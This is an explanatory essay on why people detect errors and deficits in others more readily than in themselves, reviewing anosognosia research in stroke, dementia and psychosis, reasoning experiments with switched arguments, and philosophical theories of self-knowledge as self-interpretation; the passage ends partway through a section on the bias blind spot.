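# Why others' errors are easier to see than one's own, and what this implies about self-knowledge as self-interpretation

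## What is a third-person advantage, and what are the rival accounts of self-knowledge?

People often judge other people's failings more accurately than their own. A stroke can paralyse one side of the body and leave the patient convinced that nothing is wrong, although the same patient can sometimes see that somebody else is paralysed. Healthy people show milder versions of this, such as rejecting one of their own bad arguments because they believe a stranger wrote it. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, also correct errors in a user's message that they leave uncorrected in their own. This pattern bears on an old dispute about how people know their own minds. Some philosophers and psychologists hold that people interpret themselves much as they interpret others, and they need to explain why self-interpretation is less accurate.

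*Cognitive, social and emotional processes in unawareness of illness following stroke* (Besharati, 2015) describes a bedside interview with a woman three days after a stroke in the right half of her brain. Besharati asked her to move her left arm, and she answered that she was moving it. When Besharati objected that the arm had not moved, the woman replied that Besharati had not been paying attention. Besharati also recounts a case, published by House and Hodges in 1988, of another patient who was unaware of her paralysis. When they showed her photographs of people with and without motor disabilities, she correctly picked out people who had them. They then asked which person was most like her, and she chose one in a wheelchair. One patient is weak evidence, and her choice has more than one possible explanation. She may have based it on the chair alone, or she may have known in some form that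 she could not move, even though her answers to direct questions did not show it.

Anosognosia is unawareness or denial of one's own deficit after brain damage or in brain disease. Babinski coined the word in 1914 for unawareness of paralysis after a stroke, and clinicians now also apply it to unawareness of memory loss and blindness. *The Assessment of the Motor and Non-Motor Aspects of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia* (Beccherle, Bertagnoli and Moro, 2025) gives estimates from 15% to 54.1% for how often it accompanies one-sided paralysis. The range is wide largely because researchers test for it in different ways. Because symptoms also fluctuate, a patient may answer correctly and slip back into unawareness moments later, so comparing what she says about herself with what she says about others takes more than one question of each kind.

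A person has a third-person advantage when they judge an error or deficit more accurately in somebody else, or when they view their own as somebody else would. The advantage comes in degrees. A self-specific blind spot is a failure to notice in oneself an error or deficit that one can notice in others. Imagine a patient who rates the usefulness of her own paralysed arm at nine out of ten and that of another patient's paralysed arm at five. She has a third-person advantage, but she is wrong about both arms, so calling her problem a self-specific blind spot would understate it. Neurologists have also met patients who deny both paralyses equally, and these patients have neither the advantage nor the blind spot.

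### Three meanings of "third-person"

Researchers use the phrase "third-person" for quite different arrangements, and a result from one of them does not automatically carry over to another.

Sometimes it means judging another person. In one of Besharati's experiments, the patients watched a 40-second film of a stand-in patient in a wheelchair who moved the right arm and leg on request but failed to move the left ones. The patients then rated, from 0 to 10, how well that person could tie a knot, row a boat or climb a ladder.

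In other studies, patients judge themselves from another person's point of view. Besharati also asked patients whether the physiotherapist, if present, would think they could move their left arm as normal. In a gentler version from an older questionnaire, the examiner tells the patient that the doctors have found some paralysis in her arm and asks whether she agrees. Beccherle and colleagues also class this as a question about another's point of view.

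A patient can also see herself from outside, as on video, without having to imagine anyone's opinion. The *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke* attributes the benefits of video feedback to this change of viewpoint, which may let patients get around damaged first-person monitoring. But Besharati points out that a replay also changes the timing, since the patient watches when she is no longer trying to move. Either change could explain the benefits.

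These arrangements differ in the information they give the patient. A film of a stranger gives her a different body to judge and new visual evidence about it. A replay of her own failed attempt gives her new evidence about her own body. The physiotherapist question gives her almost no new information. If she answers it more accurately than the plain question, she must already have had the relevant information, and the wording helped her use it. That would be surprising in someone who sincerely says that her arm works, but it would not show how well she judges other patients.

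One well-known question does not fit neatly into these categories. Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith (2004), in *Anosognosia for plegia*, asked 64 stroke patients with one-sided paralysis how well they could manage tasks that need both hands or both legs, and then how well the examiner could do each task if he were in the patient's current condition. Some patients who overrated themselves did not overrate the examiner. The question is about another person, but one in the patient's own condition, so she can answer "not at all" only by drawing on something she knows about that condition. The result is therefore better evidence that patients half-know about their own paralysis than that they see paralysis in others. Besharati's summary makes it sound like the latter, because it describes the comparison as one between the patient and another paralysed person.

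Besharati's own remedy is to ask separately whom the judgment is about and whose viewpoint it takes. The two can vary independently, so one can even ask whether the physiotherapist would think the patient in the film can move. Moro (2022), in *Awareness is in the eye of the observer*, makes the same separation, using "egocentric" for judgments about oneself and "allocentric" for judgments about someone else.

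### Privileged access and authority

Philosophers use "self-knowledge" to mean knowledge of one's own mental states, such as what one feels, thinks, believes or wants, so none of this is yet about self-knowledge in their sense. The woman who told Besharati that her arm was moving was wrong about her arm, but she may have been right that she believed it was moving. We therefore need a further argument to get from anosognosia to a theory of how people know their own minds. Less argument is needed when the error is in a person's own reasoning, or in her report of what she has just decided or tried to do.

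Most philosophers have thought self-knowledge special in two ways. One is privileged access, a way of knowing one's own mental states that nobody else can use to know them. The other is authority, the greater reliability that reports about one's own mind are supposed to have. The philosopher Peter Carruthers uses the terms this way in his essay *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive as knowledge of...* (National Humanities Center). Others use them differently, which has caused much confusion. *Seeing Through Ourselves* (2025), on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association, calls the greater reliability "privileged" and the exclusive method "peculiar". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003) uses "privileged access" for both.

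A person can have either feature without the other. Someone might have a way of detecting her own mental states that nobody else could use but that was unreliable. She would have privileged access but little authority. A review of Carruthers' book *The Opacity of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews makes a closely related point by analogy with eyesight. People can see directly that a thing is red, without knowing anything about its history, but they could still be wrong, even most of the time. A person might also work out her own beliefs from evidence and still do better than any onlooker, because the evidence is more readily available to her. Only the extreme view that people are infallible about their own minds makes reliability depend on directness, because inference from evidence will sometimes go wrong. Few philosophers now hold that view without heavy restrictions.

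### How Anna knows that she expects rain

Suppose that Anna believes it will rain today. The rival accounts differ over how she knows that she believes it.

On the oldest of these accounts, Anna has an inner monitor. John Locke wrote of an "internal Sense", and the twentieth-century philosopher David Armstrong of a "self-scanning process". The monitor takes Anna's mental states as input and produces representations of them. Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich (2003) and Alvin Goldman (2006) propose that it reuses the content of the state it detects. When it detects the belief that it will rain, it copies the content "it will rain" and produces "I believe that it will rain". Anna uses no evidence about herself. Her access is privileged only because of how her brain is wired, and Armstrong accepted that such a mechanism could in principle scan somebody else's mind.

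In 1994, Sydney Shoemaker objected to the inner-sense view, on which self-knowledge depends on a kind of scanner. If that view were right, he argued, a perfectly rational person's scanner could fail and leave her "self-blind", unable to tell what she believes. He thought this impossible for any rational creature that has the concept of belief. Amy Kind replied that even if all such creatures know their own minds, they might know them by inner sense.

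Gareth Evans (1982) sent Anna's attention in the opposite direction. To find out whether she believes that it will rain, she considers the weather. She looks at the clouds, recalls the forecast, and if she concludes that rain is coming she can say that she believes so. Alex Byrne later turned the procedure into a rule of inference:

> It will rain today.
> So, I believe that it will rain today.

On what philosophers call the transparency account, Anna follows a rule that takes her from "it will rain" to "I believe that it will rain". Nobody reasons from a premise without believing it, so anyone who follows the rule reaches a true conclusion, even if the day stays dry. The inference still looks absurd, because rain is no evidence about Anna's mind, and Matthew Boyle calls it "mad". The rule doesn't work for other people's beliefs, because Anna cannot go from "it will rain" to "Richard believes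 that it will rain". So it gives her a method of her own for learning what she believes, and a great deal of authority about it. Its weakness, which Nishi Shah and David Velleman pressed in 2005, is that thinking about the weather may cause Anna to form a belief that she did not hold before anyone asked. Carruthers uses "transparent" differently, for any access that needs no interpretation, including access through an inner monitor.

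Self-interpretation accounts make Anna's position much more like an onlooker's. In the classic statement of this view, *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle argued that people in principle find out about themselves in the same ways as they find out about others. An obvious objection is that Anna can know she is thinking about rain without noticing herself packing an umbrella. Ryle replied that she also overhears her own silent speech, and can learn what she thinks from it as she would learn what someone else thinks by listening to them. He granted that people have different amounts of evidence about themselves and about others, but thought some things are easier to find out about someone else. His account therefore allowed for a third-person advantage decades before anyone tested for one.

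According to Daryl Bem's self-perception theory (1967), people infer their attitudes from their own behaviour and the circumstances in which it occurs. (An attitude, in this literature, is a mental state directed at a content, such as believing, deciding or wanting something.) For example, Anna notices that she has packed an umbrella without anyone telling her to, and concludes that she expects rain. Peters (2014), in *Self-Knowledge and Consciousness of Attitudes*, lists Bem with Ryle, Krista Lawlor and several psychologists among those who doubt that people know their attitudes directly. In Lawlor's account, the evidence people use is less behavioural than in Bem's. In her example, Katherine is standing by her son's crib when the words "have another" run through her head. To learn whether she wants a second child or is only daydreaming, she imagines holding a newborn and notices how that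 makes her feel.

Carruthers has worked out the most detailed version, the interpretive sensory-access (ISA) theory. On this theory, a single mindreading faculty, the capacity to attribute mental states to people, uses sensory evidence to produce all or nearly all knowledge of attitudes, including one's own. Anna "hears" the sentence "It will rain today" in inner speech, and perhaps pictures a wet street. Peters uses this sentence to explain why Carruthers thinks interpretation is necessary. A person can say it silently without judging it to be true, so something has to settle whether it expresses a belief. A respondent to Carruthers' essay for the National Humanities Center objected that Anna can treat her inner speech as evidence of her beliefs only if she has reason to think the two usually match. It is hard to see how she could have checked this without some other route to her beliefs.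 Carruthers can answer that the faculty gives her knowledge as long as it is reliable, whether or not she could justify relying on it, but this will satisfy only people who already think reliability is enough for knowledge.

Finally, dual-method views allow both direct access and inference. They respond to experiments in which people confidently misreport their own minds. In one that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, people said they preferred a product for its quality, when all the products were identical and the item's position had apparently driven the choice. Nichols and Stich, and Goldman, accept that people often infer in such cases, but hold that an inner monitor handles the rest. If someone asks Anna what she believes about today's weather, the monitor supplies the answer. If someone asks her next month why she stayed at home, she may infer a belief about rain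 from the fact that she stayed in, and she may get it wrong. Wilson moved some way towards this view, writing in 2002 that people do have privileged access to the causes of their responses when the conscious self produced them. Carruthers objects that nobody has given a principled account of when each method operates. Many of the misreports concern ordinary thoughts that people had only just had, which a monitor ought to detect best.

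### The two questions

A third-person advantage fits the picture of people as onlookers to themselves, but it is weak evidence for that picture. A person who judges herself badly lacks authority, at least on that subject, while the rival accounts differ mostly over method, meaning whether Anna knows her own mind through a monitor or through her mindreading faculty.

It is also unclear what causes the third-person advantage if one faculty interprets both oneself and others. Such a faculty would seem to have more evidence in its owner's case, since it receives her inner speech and imagery as well as the sight of what she does. Carruthers rightly notes that more data does not always produce more reliable conclusions, but this falls well short of explaining how someone could recognise paralysis in a photograph and miss it in her own arm. Someone who believes in an inner monitor can answer more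 simply that the monitor has broken while the capacity to judge others survives. But Anna's monitor was supposed to detect beliefs, and nobody has explained why it should also track her arm.

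## Do patients who miss their own deficit recognise it in other people?

The simplest way to find out is to show a patient another paralysed person and ask about that person's arm. Vilayanur Ramachandran and Diane Rogers-Ramachandran did this in 1996 with three women in their late seventies, all in wheelchairs after a stroke that had paralysed their left sides. According to Scientific American's *Mind Over Body*, the women could converse fluently and do simple arithmetic. They also said that they could walk and use both hands, and that their hands were equally strong. They gave the same answers in front of a mirror.

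The researchers then showed each woman another person who had a paralysed left side or, in one case, was a healthy student pretending to. After establishing that this person did not move his left arm on command, they asked her whether he was moving it properly or was paralysed. One woman seemed surprised by the question and replied that of course he was paralysed, because he wasn't moving his arm. The other two said without hesitation that he was fine and was moving his arm up and down.

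Only one of the three patients had a third-person advantage. The other two patients' answers are hard to reconcile with the old idea that patients deny their paralysis because they have lost feeling in the limb, since a person doesn't need feeling in her own arm to see that someone else's isn't moving. The Ramachandrans speculated that the brain region that represents one's own body may also represent other people's, so that damage there distorts both. The woman's correct judgement of the stooge is evidence that the two representations do not overlap completely. Three patients are enough to show that both patterns exist, but too few to show how common either is.

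Marcel, Tegner and Nimmo-Smith's 2004 study was much larger, but its "other person" was the examiner, imagined in the patient's present state. Besharati estimates that between 15% and 50% of the unaware right-hemisphere patients overrated themselves more than the other person, so at least half did not. That range is best read as a rough estimate of how many patients partly know about their own paralysis. Marcel and colleagues wrote of split awareness of a single aspect of the paralysis, and they suspected some awareness behind the bizarre explanations that some patients gave of how they would manage two-handed tasks.

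### Eleven patients and a wheelchair

Moro, Pernigo and colleagues (2011), in *Phenomenology and neural correlates of implicit and emergent motor awareness*, returned to comparing patients' judgements of themselves with their judgements of another patient in the room. Their patients still did not acknowledge their paralysis 22 to 177 days after their strokes. Eleven of them said whether they could perform ten everyday actions, such as getting dressed, cutting meat, driving and dancing. After 10 to 15 minutes they answered the same questions about another patient of similar age and the same sex, who sat in front of them in a wheelchair and was also paralysed on one side. Four were unaware only of their own limitations, and seven misjudged the other patient too.

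The scores for individual patients suggest that a third-person advantage was more common than that count indicates. Moro and colleagues list how many of the ten actions each patient misjudged only for themselves, only for the other person, and for both. In total, the eleven patients were wrong about themselves in 77 of 110 judgments and wrong about the other patient in 30. Nine of the eleven made more errors about themselves. Most of the seven who were "unaware for both" had a weaker form of the advantage, with seven to nine errors about themselves and three or four about the other person. One 78-year-old woman misjudged all ten of the other patient's actions but only six of her own. A man among the seven made one error about each and was close to fully aware.

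Three of the four patients who erred only about themselves were fully aware of their other problems, such as poor memory or loss of sensation. So neither a general tendency to think well of oneself nor a general failure to monitor oneself explains their answers. The fault affected their beliefs about their own movement but not the rest of their self-assessment.

These results call for caution, partly because the questions about the patient's own abilities always came first, so everyone had already thought through the tasks once before judging the other person. The other person's wheelchair was also a strong hint, at least about walking and dancing, although a patient who reads it as a sign of disability but ignores her own wheelchair still shows the asymmetry. Moro and colleagues warn that the split between errors about oneself and errors about others appeared in few patients and needs confirming.

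### Besharati's three experiments

Besharati, Moro and colleagues (2022) compared 17 patients who were unaware of their paralysis after a right-hemisphere stroke with 17 who had similar strokes but were aware of their paralysis. In the first experiment, the patients judged their own movement, once from their own point of view and once as the physiotherapist would judge it.

According to Besharati's thesis, answers to three general questions, such as whether the left arm moved as normal, scored 0, 5 or 10 points each, with more points for more unawareness. The patients then rated themselves from 0 to 10 on seven actions that need both arms or both legs, such as shuffling cards or climbing a ladder. A completely unaware patient would score 100. Besharati varied which viewpoint came first and left five minutes between the two rounds.

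The unaware patients had a median score (the middle score of the group) of 59 when they answered for themselves and 46 when they answered for the physiotherapist. The aware patients scored 8 and 5, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The change of viewpoint therefore helped the unaware patients, and the 2022 paper confirms this for the group and in an analysis of individuals. But their score of 46 was still far above the aware patients' 5. The typical unaware patient wrongly believed that her physiotherapist, too, thought she could do much of what her paralysis prevented.

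In the second experiment, the same questions were about the stand-in patient on film. The unaware patients scored 24 and the aware patients 7.5. This time it made no difference whether patients answered for themselves or for the physiotherapist, with medians of 18 and 17 across everybody. Besharati's thesis reports the gap between the groups as statistically significant (p = 0.01), but the paper she published with her colleagues describes it as only a trend towards significance. Both versions have 17 patients in each group, so the discrepancy probably comes from the analysis, which would make the result fragile. Even the paper's version doesn't show that unaware patients judge others as well as aware patients do, because the scores were far apart and a study with groups this small can easily miss a real difference.

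Unaware patients' scores of 24 for the stand-in and 59 for themselves do not establish that they saw someone else's paralysis far more clearly. Besharati cautions that the two scores are not directly comparable, because one followed a film and the other a live interview. The patients also rated the stand-in immediately after watching the left arm fail to move, but had no such fresh demonstration of their own paralysis before rating themselves. A film of the patient's own failed attempt would be a fairer match, and such replays have restored awareness in some patients.

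Besharati's third experiment avoids the mismatch by presenting both cases in the same form. She wrote twelve short stories in which somebody has a stroke and loses movement on the left side. Six addressed the patient, with openings such as "You have had a stroke", and six were about another person, such as Peter. After each story the patient answered an open question about what a character thought or felt, then chose from three possible answers. Four more stories required ordinary inference but no reasoning about minds. Nineteen unaware and nineteen aware patients took part.

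Both groups did well on the ordinary stories. On the stroke stories, the aware patients scored 77% whether the story was about "you" or about somebody else, while the unaware patients scored 52% when it was about somebody else and 33% when it was about "you". Fifteen of the nineteen unaware patients did better on the stories about another person, twelve of them by 25 percentage points or more, and three did better on those about themselves. Across all 38 patients, the advantage for stories about another person appeared only on the simpler questions, where scores were 83% for another person and 67% for "you". On the harder questions, which followed an extension of the story, both scores were 50%.

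This experiment gives the best evidence of a third-person advantage among the stroke experiments, because its stories differed in little except whom they were about. It also shows a general weakness, since the unaware patients understood Peter less well than the aware patients did. However, Besharati adapted the stories from earlier tests, and nobody had validated the new versions. A patient who is sure that her arm works may also refuse the premise that "you" have lost the use of it. Her low score would then be another symptom of her unawareness and would reveal little about her ability to reason about her own mind.

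*What I think she thinks about my paralysed body* (Moro, 2024), again with Besharati as first author, reports an experiment with the same design and the same numbers of patients. Its main finding is that unaware patients did worse than aware ones at inferring thoughts about paralysis, both as a group and individually. The researchers treated the contrast between self and other as exploratory, but Beccherle and colleagues, whose review includes this work, conclude that the difficulty is greatest when the paralysis is the patient's own.

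### Worse at other people's minds

Unaware patients do not do well on stories that have nothing to do with paralysis, so they are not simply better at thinking about others than about themselves. In *Mentalizing the body*, Besharati, Forkel and colleagues (2016) gave two kinds of task to 15 unaware stroke patients, 15 aware ones and 15 healthy people. In one, participants had to work out how a scene looked from a particular position. In the other, they heard stories and said what a character thought. Each task had one version that called for the participant's own viewpoint and another that called for someone else's.

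The unaware patients did worse than both other groups when they had to take somebody else's viewpoint. According to the thesis, their median score on stories that required this was 31%, against 69% for the aware patients and 88% for the healthy people. When the stories called for their own viewpoint, they scored 81%, no worse than the other groups. The patients who were most unaware of their paralysis also tended to do worst on the stories about other people's thoughts.

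Most of them nevertheless passed simpler tests of whether they understood that people can hold false beliefs. In one, the Sally-Anne task, a character looks for an object where she left it, unaware that it has been moved. Eleven of the fifteen answered every false-belief question correctly, and the other four each missed one. Besharati suspects that the difficulty lies in setting aside one's own viewpoint. Patients who found it hard to hold back a response in a separate test also did worse at taking other people's viewpoints, with strong correlations in both tasks (0.75 and 0.67).

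Strokes often impair mindreading, so these patients could have done poorly at it without such damage. *Social cognitive function in stroke survivors*, a 2025 review, reports that between 15% and 64% of survivors are affected, depending on the study. The aware patients, who also did worse than the healthy people, are therefore the more useful comparison.

On neutral stories, unaware patients do well from their own viewpoint and poorly from other people's, but on stories about paralysis they do worse when the story is about themselves. Besharati notes this apparent inconsistency and suggests that distressing material about disability may push patients to take somebody else's perspective. She did not test this, and the two sets of stories vary slightly different things, because taking another person's viewpoint is not the same as answering questions about another person. Still, the third-person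 advantage is unlikely to come from a general strength in understanding others, since these patients are generally weak at that and show the advantage when the subject is paralysis.

A patient can also recognise paralysis in a stranger without much mindreading, because she only has to see that an arm stays still when someone asks its owner to move it. Someone with damaged mindreading could therefore do well in Moro's interviews and badly on Besharati's stories. This matters for theories on which people know their own minds through the same faculty they use on others, because judging a stranger's arm mostly tests vision and common sense about bodies and may reveal little about that faculty. The stories test it more directly, and on them unaware patients did worse with other people's minds as well as with their own imagined situation.

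### Does the physiotherapist question bring out the patient's own judgment?

A physiotherapist on a stroke ward works with the patient's limbs and has very likely told her that her left arm is paralysed. When Besharati asked what the physiotherapist would think, a patient could have answered from memory and reported an opinion she rejects, much as a man may know that his doctor thinks he drinks too much and still disagree. Such an answer would be correct, but it would not mean that she judged her own arm better from the outside. Beccherle and colleagues similarly worry that patients who are interviewed repeatedly may learn the expected answers.

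Some of Besharati's results fit this reading. Patients who scored 31% on stories about other people's viewpoints seem ill-equipped to work out what a physiotherapist would conclude, and remembering what she said is easier. Taking the physiotherapist's viewpoint also didn't change how they rated the stand-in on film, whom no physiotherapist had discussed with them. But their ratings of the stand-in were already fairly low, which left less room for improvement.

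Other results fit less well with the idea that patients simply repeat what staff have told them. A patient who did so ought to have scored close to zero, but the median was 46. Staff have also probably never told a patient that she cannot row a boat or shuffle cards, so she would have to infer this from remarks about her arm. Remembered remarks would help most with the three general questions, which carry up to 30 of the 100 points, more than enough to account for the fall from 59 to 46. If the improvement came mainly from the seven actions, memory alone would be a poor explanation. Besharati combined all ten items into one total, so we cannot tell which questions produced the improvement.

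Patients may also have information of their own about a deficit that their answers to direct questions do not show. Moro and colleagues asked their twelve unaware patients to pick up large objects, such as a basin and a tray of glasses, and hold them level, which takes two hands or one hand near the middle. All twelve said that they would use both hands. Two then gripped every object at its far right end, as if the left hand were about to take the other side. Five moved the right hand towards the middle on at least three of the five objects, as a person with one working hand would have to, and the remaining five were inconsistent. Inattention to the left side of space does not explain the grips at the far right, because five aware patients with that problem gripped the objects at or near the centre. Staff are also unlikely to have told the patients where to put their hands. *Beliefs in Right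 Hemisphere Syndromes*, a 2025 review, describes others who deny their paralysis but avoid tasks that need the paralysed limb.

This shows that some patients' brains use information about the paralysis which the patients deny in words, but not that patients use the same information to answer the physiotherapist question. Memory is less of a worry with Marcel's question about the examiner, because nobody tells a patient how well the examiner would tie a knot in her condition, though she could still apply to him what she had heard about herself. A better test would ask about an observer who has never told the patient anything, such as a visitor watching her through a window as she tries to lift a tray. If her answers improved as much for the visitor as for the physiotherapist, she could not be quoting anyone.

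Clinicians have a practical interest in the answer. In 2021 an international group that included Moro published a 40-item battery for anosognosia, tested on 131 stroke patients. Some of its questions are about how others see the patient's illness. A patient who improves on those questions may be regaining awareness, or may only have learned what the staff believe.

### Alzheimer's disease and the spouse who has not changed

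Paralysis after a stroke is sudden and visible, whereas memory loss in Alzheimer's disease comes on gradually, and a patient has to remember her failures to learn from them. *Metacognition and Perspective-Taking in Alzheimer's Disease* (Bertrand, Landeira-Fernandez and Mograbi, 2016) reports that estimates of how many patients are unaware of their impairments range from 23% to 81%. Researchers often study patients' metacognition (judging or regulating one's own thinking) by asking them to predict their test scores and comparing the predictions with the results.

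In several such studies, patients predicted a caregiver's score well and their own badly. The researchers concluded that the patients could no longer update their knowledge of their own abilities, but could still do so for other people. However, the caregivers' memories had not declined as the patients' had. Suppose that a husband and wife could each once remember eight words from a list, and that he still remembers eight but she now remembers three. If she predicts eight for both of them, she is right about him and wrong about herself, although both predictions rest on equally old knowledge. She may be just as slow to notice changes in other people as in herself, and this comparison would not show it because his memory has not changed.

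Duke and colleagues tried to get round this by adding a fictional patient with moderate cognitive impairment. Patients and their spouses estimated their own scores, each other's and the fictional patient's, before and after a word-list memory test and a test of verbal fluency. Everyone first saw the typical scores for the relevant age groups. The patients again overestimated their own scores and judged their spouses' accurately. They also overestimated the fictional patient's scores, but so did their spouses.

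Healthy people made the same mistake about the fictional person, so the patients' disease cannot explain it. It may be hard to turn "moderate impairment" into a number of words, or the typical scores may have pulled everybody's guesses upwards. Bertrand and colleagues conclude that the results do not settle whether the patients are unaware only of their own deficits. Latgé-Tovar, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *The use of virtual reality as a perspective-taking manipulation to improve self-awareness*, add that the patients overestimated themselves relative to their caregivers but not relative to the fictional person, so the second comparison showed no third-person advantage. The patients also overestimated themselves less after taking the tests, so they could learn something from a performance while it was fresh.

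A different group of researchers asked people with Alzheimer's disease how hard a task was for them and how hard it would be for somebody else their age. The patients expected others to do about as well as themselves. The researchers thought this showed that the patients had trouble putting themselves in another person's position. A simpler possibility is that a patient who believes her memory is still normal expects other people her age to match it, in which case her only mistake would be about her own memory.

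Vignettes, which are short written descriptions of people, have given more encouraging results. In one study that Bertrand and colleagues review, people with dementia read about somebody with early dementia, somebody with advanced dementia and a healthy older person. They identified the problems correctly and gave suitable advice. Some, including people with limited awareness of their own condition, said unprompted that the description fitted them. This avoids the problem of the unchanged spouse, since the patients were judging strangers with real deficits. But a vignette sets out the symptoms in a few sentences that the reader can look back at, whereas people with dementia have to notice and remember the signs of their own decline over months with a failing memory. The comparison would be fairer if they also read a description of their own recent lapses without knowing whose they were.

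Latgé-Tovar and colleagues suggest using virtual reality to vary the patient's viewpoint in lifelike tasks, such as errands in a simulated city. A headset can give a person the sense of inhabiting a virtual body. The researchers hope to observe performance and self-assessment together, and to rely less on verbal reports, which dementia makes harder to give. Their paper is a review and a proposal and reports no experiment, so there is still no result from virtual reality on whether people with Alzheimer's disease judge themselves better when they see themselves from outside.

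### Psychosis

Many people with schizophrenia do not think they are ill. Bertrand and colleagues describe a study in which such patients read vignettes and accurately sorted them into psychiatric illness, medical illness and no illness, but did not apply the psychiatric label to themselves.

Patients who recognise a delusion in someone else but not in themselves may not have a self-specific blind spot, because they have different evidence about their own case. When a woman who believes that her neighbours are poisoning her reads about a stranger with the same belief, she has no reason to think that the stranger's neighbours are guilty, so illness is the natural explanation. In her own case, she thinks she has tasted the poison. She could be applying the same standards to both people and reaching different conclusions because the facts seem different to her. To rule this out, a vignette would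 have to include the experiences that make her own belief convincing to her.

In another study that Bertrand and colleagues review, patients with psychosis watched a video, either of themselves during an acute episode or of an actor playing someone with acute psychosis. Both groups became more aware of their psychotic symptoms afterwards. Since watching an actor also helped, the benefit cannot depend entirely on seeing oneself. Recognising the symptoms in another person may have given some patients a description they could then apply to themselves.

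As with the stroke patients, recognising a disorder in others does not imply skill at reading their minds. According to *First- and Third-Person Perspectives in Psychotic Disorders and Mood Disorders*, people with schizophrenia have difficulty judging other people's mental states. A patient who sorts vignettes correctly may do so because she knows what illnesses look like. Pia, Amador and colleagues (2026), in *Anosognosia in neurological and psychiatric disorders*, think it unlikely that any single mechanism explains impaired awareness across all these conditions. This is a reason not to treat the results from stroke, dementia and psychosis as repeated tests of one hypothesis.

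The table sets out the main comparisons, with the sense of "third-person" in each.

| Study | Sense of "third-person" | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ramachandran and Rogers-Ramachandran, 1996 | Another paralysed person, seen live | Two of three unaware patients also denied the other person's paralysis |
| Marcel and colleagues, 2004 | The examiner, imagined in the patient's condition | 15% to 50% of unaware right-hemisphere patients overrated themselves more |
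| Moro and colleagues, 2011 | Another paralysed patient, seen live | Four of eleven unaware for themselves only, seven for both; 77 errors about themselves and 30 about the other patient |
| Moro, 2022, first experiment | The patient's own movement, as the physiotherapist would judge it | Unawareness fell from 59 to 46 out of 100; aware patients scored 8 and 5 |
| Moro, 2022, second experiment | A stand-in patient on film | Unaware patients 24, aware patients 7.5; significant in the thesis, a trend in the paper |
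| Besharati, 2015, third experiment | Stories about another person with a stroke | Unaware patients 52% about the other person and 33% about "you"; aware patients 77% on both |
| Besharati and colleagues, 2016 | Another person's viewpoint, in stories unrelated to paralysis | Unaware patients 31%, aware patients 69%, healthy people 88% |
| Duke and colleagues | A spouse, and a fictional patient | Patients judged their spouses accurately and overestimated themselves; patients and caregivers both overestimated the fictional patient |
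| Dementia vignettes, in Bertrand and colleagues | A stranger in a written description | Patients identified the problem and gave suitable advice |
| Schizophrenia vignettes, in Bertrand and colleagues | A stranger in a written description | Patients unaware of their own illness classified the cases accurately |

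## Do healthy people catch errors in others that they miss in themselves?

Brain damage or illness could explain every third-person advantage described so far. If healthy people show the advantage too, it can arise from the ordinary way people judge themselves. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) looked for it by having people judge their own arguments without knowing the arguments were theirs.

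In the first experiment, 237 people in the United States solved five short logic problems online. For each problem they chose one of five answers and explained their choice in writing. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and an explanation that supposedly came from another participant. They also saw their own earlier answer, which they could change if the other person's explanation persuaded them.

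On the fourth problem, the researchers switched the answers. Participants who had answered wrongly read that they had given the right answer, and those who had answered correctly read that they had given the most common wrong one. The researchers presented each participant's real answer as a stranger's, together with the argument the participant had written a few minutes earlier. Researchers have since relabelled the answers of language models in a similar way.

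Afterwards the researchers described the trick, and 47% of participants said they had not noticed it. These participants rejected their own argument 56% of the time and stuck with an answer they had never given. They rejected 66% of their arguments for wrong answers and 41% of their arguments for right ones, so they were fairly good at telling the two apart.

A second experiment, with 174 people, tested how critical people are of an argument while they are writing it. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change their minds while writing. Most kept their first answer, and they abandoned wrong answers hardly more often than right ones (17% and 13%). The experimenters then showed participants one of their own arguments as if it were a stranger's. Those who didn't notice rejected it 58% of the time (69% for wrong answers and 43% for right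 ones).

### The participants who noticed

Trouche and colleagues left out everyone who said they had noticed the switch, which was 53% of participants in the first experiment and 46% in the second. Those excluded tended to be the better reasoners, at least on that problem. In the first experiment, 64% of those who had solved it said they noticed, against 41% of those who had got it wrong. In the second, it was 61% against 30%.

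The remaining participants therefore judged a higher proportion of bad arguments than the full group would have, which raises the overall rejection rate. If the excluded people would have rejected good and bad arguments at the same rates as everyone else, the effect is small, and the figures of 56% and 58% fall to about 53% and 54%. But people who can solve a problem may also be better at recognising a good argument for the solution, and would then reject fewer of their own good arguments. The experiments establish a third-person advantage only for roughly half of the participants, the half who did worse on that problem.

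Many of the people who said they had noticed the alteration probably had not. Only 32% of them in the first experiment and 40% in the second could say which problem the researchers had altered, and random guessing among the five problems would be right 20% of the time. Trouche and colleagues preferred to exclude some participants who had been fooled rather than include any who had not.

Participants who missed the switch also finished with more right answers than they started with, 62% against 41% in the first experiment. Most of that gain comes from the design, because participants who had been wrong were now shown the right answer as their own and only had to keep it. If every participant had kept the answer shown as theirs, 59% would have finished with the right one. The difference in rejection rates between good and bad arguments is much better evidence, because people who always kept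 that answer would have rejected both kinds equally.

### Authorship or agreement?

The switch changed both the supposed author of the argument and the side the participant thought she was on, because her own argument now opposed "her" answer. Trouche and colleagues point out that people scrutinise arguments when they disagree with the conclusion and are lenient when they agree with it, even if somebody else wrote the argument. A person nearly always agrees with the conclusion of an argument she has just written, so agreement alone may explain why she overlooks its flaws.

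Experimenters could separate the two explanations by showing people a stranger's bad argument for the answer those people had given. If people accepted it as readily as their own, their blind spot would cover any argument they agree with, whoever made it. They would still catch more errors in other people's arguments in everyday life, because they usually disagree with those, but this would be little evidence about how they know their own minds.

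Trouche and colleagues favour this sort of explanation. According to Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's argumentative theory, reasoning works best in discussion. A speaker can open with a weak argument, because a listener will object if it fails and the speaker can then repair it. The listener has to be more careful, because a bad argument might mislead her.

### The bias blind spot

People also think they are less biased than others, which psychologists call the bias blind spot. *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment* (Pronin, 2006) describes studies in which participants read about common biases and rated how prone they and other people were to each. Students rated themselves less prone than their classmates and the average American, and travellers at an airport rated themselves less prone than the other travellers there. Doctors think gifts from drug companies sway their colleagues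 but not themselves.

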